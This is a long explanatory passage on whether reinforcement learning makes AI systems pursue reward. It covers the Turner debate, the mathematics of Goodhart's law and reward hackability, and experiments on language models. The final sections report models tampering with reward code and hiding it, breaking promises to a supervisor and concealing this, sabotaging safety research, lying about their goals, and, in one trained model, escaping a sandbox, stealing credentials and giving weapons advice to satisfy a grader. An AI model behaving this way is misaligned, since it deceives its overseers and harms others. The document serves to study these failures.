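Turner's critics mostly accepted the update rule but disputed how much it proves. Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that some RL systems do optimise reward, mainly citing AlphaZero. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. Its network's estimate of each position may be wrong, but a search that runs long enough reaches finished games, where the true reward is known. When programs of this type are ahead, they give up pieces or territory if this makes victory more certain, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin. A program that had only learned habits associated with winning, such as capturing pieces, would not play like this.

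Turner answered that AlphaZero's search relies mostly on the network's learned estimates, so the system as a whole does not directly optimise the reward. Branwen thought this made no difference, because the network only stores the results of earlier searches to save time.

Branwen is right that AlphaZero plans to get what its reward measures, which is winning a simulated game. But AlphaZero cannot represent the computer that records the result, which is why Cohen expects his own argument to fail for chess. AlphaZero therefore shows that an RL system can pursue the outcome its designers reward, but not that one would want to tamper with the reward signal.

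Another of Branwen's replies applies even to the methods Turner had limited his essay to. It involves a machine with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. If REINFORCE trains a simple network without memory while the left lever is the rewarded one, the network learns to pull the left lever. When someone secretly swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one until more training slowly undoes the habit. A network with memory can instead be shown its past rewards and trained through many swaps. After a swap, it might pull the wrong lever five times, get nothing, and abruptly switch to the other without any change to its weights. REINFORCE has then produced a system that tracks reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it.

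This shows that nothing in the update rule prevents a policy from pursuing reward. But the result depends on showing the network its rewards. Language models do not normally see their numerical reward while they work, though they often see test results or a user's reaction, which can serve the same purpose.

Cohen made a related argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, using the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to work out early what earns points and then pursue it. A Twitter user replied that people do this by using their existing ideas about what counts as success in a game. Cohen thought this was equivalent to deliberately optimising reward. He expected an agent that had learned to optimise reward in games to try it elsewhere and find that it worked there too.

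The example shows that a versatile agent must be able to work out what is being scored. It is less clear that the agent would do so when it already knows its task, or that it would care more about the score than about the task. Cohen's point about humans is stronger. Turner had used humans as evidence that RL does not produce reward maximisers, but Cohen noted that people have many innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that appear before any experience could have reinforced them. Because reward is only part of what trains a human brain, people are weak evidence about systems that learn from reward alone.

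One of Turner's supporters complained in the comments that the community around LessWrong had completely missed that reward only scales each update. Another commenter, who was in Russell's group at Berkeley from 2017 to 2021, disagreed and said people had described policy gradients in much this way since at least 2016. According to this commenter, people knew the update rule but still reasoned about optimal agents, partly because these were easier to analyse and partly because the most impressive systems of the time, such as AlphaGo, searched for actions that scored well on a learned objective. Many people expected advanced AI to work the same way. The commenter accepted that this expectation had turned out wrong for language models, and that people had often confused a policy that training had optimised for reward with one that was optimal for reward.

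If this account is right, researchers made a reasonable guess about which kind of RL would matter, but developers later used another. That would still have misdirected some work, but it would be too harsh to say that the field misunderstood RL from the start. The guess could still turn out to be right if developers return to systems that plan explicitly.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* adds that the people who design RL methods want high reward and keep the methods that achieve it. If a method that produced reward maximisers scored best, they might adopt it without knowing that it produced them. Turner agreed that this was worth pointing out but thought this selection pressure was probably too weak to have that effect.

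Pretrained language models are a more serious problem for the 2022 essay. The rubbish robot has no thoughts about reward early in training, so there are none to reinforce. But before its first RL update, a language model has already learned about reward, RL and AI systems that cheat. If it happens to reason about what will score well, and its answer does score well, the update strengthens that reasoning. Turner noted in 2022 that starting with a pretrained model changes the situation in ways he had not analysed.

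### What Turner conceded in 2025

In December 2025 Turner returned to the subject because people kept asking whether cheating by language models had proved him wrong. He withdrew his argument that reward-seeking was unlikely to become a system's main goal because the system would not know about reward early in RL. He wrote that he had not understood in 2022 that language models are already "literate" when RL begins.

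He now thought it more likely that a system would come to optimise reward, and gave two further reasons. Models learn from their training text that intelligent AIs always seek reward, and may do the same once they think of themselves as intelligent AIs. He also believed developers could easily make a model put reward first, perhaps just by telling it to.

He kept his main conclusion. He argued that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had used "reward hacking" to mean both trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, which he calls reward optimisation, and specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He wrote that the observed cases were "basically pure specification gaming", which his 2022 essay had not ruled out. He supported this with an Anthropic experiment in which Claude almost never modified its own reward function.

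This is too strong by his own definitions. He counts it as reward optimisation when a system overwrites a reward function to return the maximum, and METR had caught o3 replacing an evaluation function with one that always reported success. This one incident does not show why o3 cheated or that it reliably prefers reward to finished work, but the behaviour is hard to call pure specification gaming.

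Turner also admitted that nobody knew how to test reliably for a model's motives. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be pursuing reward for its own sake, but it may also be using a figure of speech, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, or pursuing some other goal that reward would help it reach.

He ended with predictions that others could check. He does not expect RL to turn a system into a reward optimizer spontaneously. To prove him wrong, a credible published result would have to show an RL-trained system that meets three conditions:

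- Given a clear choice, it takes a higher reward signal without completing the task over completing the task without the signal, more than 70 percent of the time and across varied tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard RL training, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward, and does not merely find an unintended way to complete the task.

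A second, stricter prediction is about the cause of the behaviour. It would fail only if the first prediction failed and researchers also found evidence that the behaviour did not come from stories about bad AI. They could find such evidence by reproducing the behaviour in a model that had read nothing about AI, or by removing the model's stereotypes of misbehaving AI with a method already shown to be reliable and seeing the behaviour persist. A credible analysis tracing the behaviour to RL alone would also count.

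The third condition leaves out the possibility that a model chooses every action according to what it believes its grader will reward, but never tampers with the grader. Højmark and colleagues would call this reward-seeking, and Turner's definition of reward optimisation also allows for it. But both of his predictions could come true even if such models were common.

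## Theory on imperfect objectives under any method of optimisation

When Loosemore argued that lessons about an unbuildable machine would not apply to real ones, nobody in the thread replied with a proof. The best answer does not depend on RL. On this view, the problem comes from optimising a proxy, and any method that optimises the same proxy hard enough will have the same problem. It would then matter much less whether a trained system pursues reward, or whether it was trained with reward at all.

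Economists had this idea long before AI researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the law mathematically in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal as someone selects for higher and higher values of the measure.

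### Choosing the best of 1,000 options

Suppose someone has to choose among 1,000 options, such as job applicants or programs for steering a boat. The options' true values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chooser cannot observe these values directly and sees only a score for each option, which is its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The chooser takes the option with the highest score.

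The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. True value and error have equal variance, so each makes up half of the winning score on average, and the winner's true value averages about 2.3.

The score therefore makes the winner look twice as good as it is. Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, which gives an average true value of 0, and it works better with more options. With a million options, the winner's expected score is 6.9 and its expected true value is 3.4.

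Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that are related to the true value. If the true value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, the true value's share of a very high score is

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the share is one half, as above. The numerator is the covariance between the score and the true value. So if everything is normally distributed, selecting on any score positively correlated with the true value will improve the true value.

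The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The winning score is then typically in the hundreds, but the winner's expected true value is less than 0.01. A score that high is far more likely to come from an enormous error than from a good option with a moderate error, so choosing the option with the highest score is little better than choosing at random.

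El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar pattern when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law, another heavy-tailed distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value rises, then falls back to where it was without any selection. They estimate that even with a correlation of 0.9 between the score and the true value, selecting less than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. If the worst options also have the heaviest-tailed errors, selection can lower the true value without limit.

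El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The test used to choose the algorithm underestimated this effect. They generated 100,000 versions of the algorithm at random and picked the one with the best test score. Test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8, but the chosen version's true score was 986, and the highest true score among the versions was 56,539. None of the versions learned from reward. The procedure was the same as generating boat controllers at random and keeping the top scorer, and it failed in the same way.

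### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

These examples depend on assumptions about errors. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* avoids such assumptions by asking whether it is ever possible for an improvement on the proxy to make the true outcome worse. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions, one true and one a proxy. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

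J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, the two reward functions disagree about which policy is better.

Skalse and his co-authors proved that hackability is almost unavoidable. If the set of policies contains all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same is true if the set is limited to nearly optimal policies, or to policies with almost no randomness.

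The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum. The sum counts how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less, and multiplies each count by the reward for that action. Each reward function is therefore like a flat, tilted surface above the space of possible counts, where height is the policy's value. If two surfaces tilt in different directions, some small change in the counts raises the value on one and lowers it on the other. Stochastic policies allow such a change because their probabilities can shift by any small amount.

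In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1 point, but the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot must choose with certainty whether to clean each room, the proxy is unhackable, because it never scores a truly worse choice higher. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on both measures. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 90 percent earns 0.9 on the proxy but is truly worth 1.9, so the proxy scores the worse policy higher.

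Little of this depends on RL as a training method. The definition needs only two ways of scoring and a set of things to score, and the paper counts any search that tends towards higher proxy reward as optimisation. The proof does use the mathematics of sequential decision problems, in which each of an agent's actions affects the situations that follow. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again without the weighted sum. It compares the slopes of the two values at each policy. If the slopes ever point in different directions, a small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. Otherwise, the two values rank all policies alike. This argument also covers a planner with the correct reward but an inaccurate model of the world.

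The usual objection to this theorem is that it is too general to guide practice. Suppose the proxy gave the cleaning robot 0.999 points for the kitchen instead of 0. The theorem would still class the pair as hackable, just as it would with a terrible proxy. Yet a robot that maximised this proxy would clean all three rooms, and the proxy could never rank a policy above one that was truly better by more than a thousandth of a point.

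Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, although an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change by chance. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than the theorem, which proves only that a useful but imperfect proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly. The proxy that gives 0.999 points for the kitchen does this too, yet a robot can fully maximise it without doing any harm. An engineer needs to know how far a particular proxy can be optimised safely.

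### How far a correlated proxy can be trusted

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tries to answer that question, starting with how people choose proxies. A designer imagines normal behaviour and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, the goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which is a sensible measure for human drivers. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

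Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as normal human driving. A proxy must have a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under this policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of its standard deviations. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. If the new policy often does things that the base policy almost never did, χ² is very large and the guarantee disappears.

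This inequality has a short proof that doesn't rely on RL. The proxy is the sum of a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. χ² limits how much a change in behaviour can raise the average of the remainder, so any proxy gain above that limit must include some true gain. The inequality therefore also applies to the example with normal errors, where *r* is about 0.71 and the "base policy" is picking at random.

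| Number of options | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | None | 2.29 |

The guarantee stops at 13 options, although choosing among more would still help. It is this cautious because the shape of the errors is unknown, so the inequality also has to hold for heavy-tailed errors with finite variance.

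Laidlaw and colleagues turned the inequality into a training method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty based on χ². They tested it in four simulated environments and on a language model trained with RLHF, and compared it with the usual RLHF penalty, KL divergence. The KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each situation but not how often each situation arises. The table shows the true reward (higher is better).

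| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

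Optimising the proxy made every result worse than the base policy without a penalty, and better with the χ² penalty. However, the table shows each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers cannot usually measure. In the RLHF test, the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. Still, this is a practical answer to the complaint that theory in this area is too general. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

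### When a penalty for drifting fails

Most developers who use RLHF rely on a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point, where the reward model is more accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL penalty, while being no more useful than the starting model.

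Suppose the chance that the starting model's response scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail. Changing the model so that 1 percent of its responses score above 1,000 raises the average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.15. If 1 response in 100,000 scores above a million instead, the average still rises by at least 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The policy can therefore get the same gain with almost no KL divergence if its high scores are rarer and more extreme. If those scores come from errors in the reward model, the policy's responses are no better than before.

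This trick does not work with a light tail. If the chance of scoring above *t* shrinks like e⁻ᵗ, either change incurs a penalty of about 10 units. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

They found much the same division between heavy and light tails without RL or a KL penalty, by selecting outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. The choice of reward therefore matters more here than the choice of optimisation method. A reward with an upper limit would prevent this failure but can introduce another. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to avoid huge losses.

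To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 responses from a language model with one of them. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for unusual strings with very high scores, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

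This is reassuring about catastrophic failure, but it doesn't explain why true quality falls in experiments when developers optimise light-tailed reward models too hard. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post on the same question, explains that the independence assumption was meant to show that outcomes can be bad even when error and value are unrelated. This assumption makes the negative results stronger but the positive ones weaker.

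Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much independence matters. Let true values be standard normal, and suppose scores are exact except for options with values between −1 and 1, whose scores have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero for every true value. But extremely high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre options, because only they have errors. The paper says the winner's expected true value approaches 0 as selection increases. It actually approaches 1, because options with values near 1 need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. The paper's conclusion that more selection eventually stops helping still holds.

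### What *Against Proxy Optimization* denies

Some proxies fail without any random error, because they leave out things that matter. The philosopher Sven Neth analyses this case in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In the model, the world has several valuable features, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy counts only some of them. If optimisation settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise moving resources from an omitted feature to a measured one would raise the proxy further.

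In Neth's example, the features are happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). Neither can be negative, the world is worth *x* + *y*, and resources limit it to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximising it leads to *x* ≈ 4.25 and *y* = 0, a world worth about 4.25. That is worse than before if the world started with 3 of each feature, worth 6, but slightly better if it started with 2 of each, worth 4.

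Despite his paper's title, Neth accepts that proxies are useful when the real goal is too complicated to measure, and that maximising one can improve matters in the short run. He objects to maximising a fixed proxy indefinitely. He does not reject the practice of describing AI systems as optimising proxies, and he calls proxy failure "a useful lens" for understanding how RLHF goes wrong. His paper therefore supports the idea of a shared problem and does not support Loosemore.

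Neth rejects Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's explanation of when proxies fail. Their condition, called Compactness, guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall low enough. The happiness example meets this condition, yet a world that starts with 2 of each still improves. Compactness also excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail for such goals.

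He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and that any possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The condition holds if the world starts with 3 of each feature, but not if it starts with 2. When it holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than at the start.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the condition called Actual Balance. Optimisation drives the omitted feature to its minimum, and Actual Balance stipulates that every world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Whether a real proxy meets the condition depends on what it omits and how much that matters, which is not a purely mathematical question. The result also does not specify how long the decline would take. Neth suggests stopping when the true outcome starts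 to get worse, but admits that this is often hard to detect.

### What depends on sequential decisions

The results about selection, Neth's conclusions and the inequality behind *Correlated Proxies* apply to any optimiser, including a hiring committee. The theorem about the KL penalty concerns an objective common in RLHF, but it describes the policies that score well on this objective, however they are found. These results come as close as anything to the proof missing from the debate over Loosemore's essay. They prove that a bad proxy can mislead other optimisers as well as RL, but not that it does so equally often.

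Other results apply only when a system acts over many steps. In the insulin simulation, the proxy included the cost of insulin, so a policy could improve its score by giving slightly less at each step. A penalty on individual actions failed there because each dose stayed close to the base policy's, even as the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a chatbot writing a single reply avoids this problem because penalising actions and penalising situations are then equivalent. They expect the two to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

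*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how errors build up in a system that plans with an inaccurate model of the world. Suppose the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point, and the system can earn between 0 and 1 points per step. If the system looks about 10 steps ahead, it can earn up to 10 points in total. A simple version of the paper's bound then guarantees that if the model rates one plan more than 1 point above another, the second plan isn't actually more than 1 point better than the first. At 100 steps, both thresholds rise to 100 points, which is the possible total, so the bound guarantees nothing.

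Even these results don't require RL. They would apply equally to a hand-programmed planner or the best of a million random controllers. The theory leaves open how likely each method is to find the policies that exploit a proxy. A random search may never produce one, while RL can build on each partial success, so the choice of training method could still greatly affect how often reward gaming happens.

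## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning makes language models pursue reward

The RL update rule does not determine whether a language model will come to pursue reward, so researchers have to find out by experiment. They can infer little about a model's motives from its good performance alone.

In an early experiment on how far cheating spreads from one task to others, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that were easy to game. In the earlier tasks the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in later ones by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, which it had not had during training. It overwrote its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also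 tried to hide the change.

Models that learn milder kinds of gaming can therefore go on to tamper with their reward, but this was extremely rare even though the researchers had designed the curriculum to lead towards it. Anthropic presented the work as a study of what could happen in principle. The result is also weak evidence about motive, since a model might edit its reward code either because it wants reward or because it has learned to take shortcuts with any file it can open.

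### Teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested motive more directly. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

The obvious way to test whether a model pursues reward is to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 reasoned that a conflict between the grader's preferences and users' preferences was a test, and it wrote the code that users preferred. In another, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer looked loyal to users even though its reasoning was reward-seeking.

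Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model's weights, using synthetic document fine-tuning. They first describe an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code that uses list comprehensions. A language model extracts facts from this description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one of these, a video script, solutions with comprehensions pass 96 percent of code quality checks. The researchers then train the model they are studying to predict the text of the documents, as in pretraining. The documents cover only what the grader prefers, because if they showed AI systems writing comprehensions to please a grader, the model might just imitate them.

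Teaching a model a single belief was not enough to identify its goal. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and started using them. Similarly, a model whose only goal is to help users might adopt the grader's style because it assumes that users like it too.

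The solution was to train two copies of the model on opposite sets of documents. In copy A's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In copy B's documents, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

gap = (share of A's programs with comprehensions) − (share of B's programs with comprehensions)

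If copy A uses comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and copy B in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A model that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero. Since the two copies start identical and their documents differ only in who prefers what, a large positive gap means beliefs about the grader affected the code.

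A difference in percentages can be misleading near 0, where a percentage can't fall much further, or near 100, where it can't rise much further. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each share *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 60 percent is 0.4 and a rise from 89 to 99 percent is 2.5.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in almost every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its intended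 preference least well. That may be right, but the method can still find a preference for the grader in a model meant to please users, so it is more trustworthy for comparing versions of one model than for judging a single model.

### What changed while OpenAI trained o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) from the development of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from an RL run meant to improve o3's capabilities and had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that the public used.

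The researchers tested three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. They compared four authorities in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They needed 36 fine-tuned copies of every checkpoint, because each combination of a style choice and a pair of authorities had two opposite sets of documents.

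Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more than earlier ones did, regardless of which other authority the documents set it against. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. Those gaps should also have grown if the only difference were that later checkpoints absorbed documents better. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on a set of realistic programming exercises.

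Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because quotation marks are harmless. A model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its programming task. One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other copy learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership insists on finishing the task at any cost. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

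| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if it did not finish. It made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but each percentage comes from about 300 runs.

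The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it had seen any documents, so the gap does not mean that the documents taught it to break them. The big change came when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promises even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, so its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all of them discussed honesty.

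In a second test, where a model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small early in training and large later.

This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during one RL run, but it covers only that run and one family of models, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they would not know whether the model was free of it or had failed to absorb the documents. Each measurement is also made on a fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuning could have changed more than the model's beliefs about graders.

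Anthropic also has evidence that does not depend on documents. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to game differently from those that are hard to game, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This suggests that the model was using information about the grader, not just writing about it.

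Neither method shows why a model seeks its grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, which Højmark and colleagues call terminal reward-seeking. Or it might seek approval as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from modifying it, which they call instrumental. Both kinds would produce the same gap. The difference matters for safety because an instrumental reward-seeker has other goals that it may pursue once graders no longer have power over it. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from Apollo, suggests that reward-seeking in current models is more likely terminal.

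The o3 results do not meet all of Turner's criteria for proving him wrong. They satisfy his requirement that the behaviour come from ordinary RL, at least if the documents changed only the model's beliefs. But he also required that the model usually prefer a higher reward signal to a completed task, and that it try to influence the signal itself. The late checkpoint broke its promise in order to complete the task, and changing the style of quotation marks does not interfere with a grader. The results do count against a broader reading of his 2022 essay, that reward would rarely be an important motive for a trained system.

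### From gaming tests to other misbehaviour

The o3 checkpoints differ in how much RL they had, but a long RL run changes many things at once. Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that had specifically learned to game tests, gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained them with RL on programming tasks. The reward depended only on whether the tests passed, and both learned to edit the test files.

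For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points when the choice was between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model had learned something more general than that one trick. In Kimi K2.5 the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's earlier impression that Kimi took to reward-seeking more slowly. The experiment does not separate the effect of cheating from the effect of RL. Doing so would require putting another copy of each model through the same RL with tests it could not edit.

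Learning to cheat can also lead to behaviour that no grader has rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in prompts or by training it on documents. They then trained it with RL on programming environments that Anthropic uses to train its own models and in which those methods worked.

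The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it tried to sabotage the research. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when somebody asked the model about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers, then made up an answer about wanting to help people.

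A desire for reward does not easily explain this behavior. Sabotaging a safety study earned the model nothing in training, and a model that only wanted to pass tests would be unlikely to have the goal of hacking a company's servers. More likely, the model learned from its own cheating that it was the sort of AI that behaves badly, and then behaved badly in other ways.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a remedy based on this idea, which they call inoculation prompting. Developers change the instructions during RL to explicitly allow cheating. The model still cheats and receives the same reward, but it is no longer breaking a rule. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of such prompts. One asks the model to cheat whenever it can because this will help the developers find weaknesses in their environments. Another makes passing the grading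 script the goal. Other prompts discourage cheating, for example by warning that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat so blatantly.

Giving the model permission to cheat greatly reduced its other misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. A model that learns to cheat despite a warning also learns to disobey its instructions.

The update formula contains the reward and the action, but not what the action means to the model. In this experiment, models rewarded for the same kind of cheating developed very different dispositions depending on how the prompt described the cheating. So knowing what a grader rewards is not enough to predict a model's motives.

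Inoculation prompting does not remove the cheating and may not remove all of the harm. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and others suggesting that common remedies can leave misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment, ordinary safety training using RLHF on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks.

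*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training on documents could give the same protection as a prompt. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating on rewards as compatible with being a well-behaved AI, then trained it with RL on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by stopping the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

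This concern also applies to the o3 study, which used documents to change beliefs too. But if documents leave only shallow beliefs, the study's measured gaps are most likely too small, because a model that fails to recall what its grader prefers cannot act on it. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the documents in some environments. Shallow beliefs would not easily explain a gap of 78 points.

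### A model that behaves well until it sees a grader

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a larger scale in August 2026, with a different outcome. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were easy to game. They wanted to approximate what a real training run might produce if a company did little to prevent cheating. They called the trained model Hacker-Opus.

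In simulated tests of hacking ability, Hacker-Opus broke out of its isolated computer, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. It often wrote about getting a high score in its reasoning. The version of the model from before training on gameable environments never made unauthorised attacks, so that training is the likely cause.

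When there was no obvious grader and no way to score well by misbehaving, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond its current task. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hacker-Opus refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

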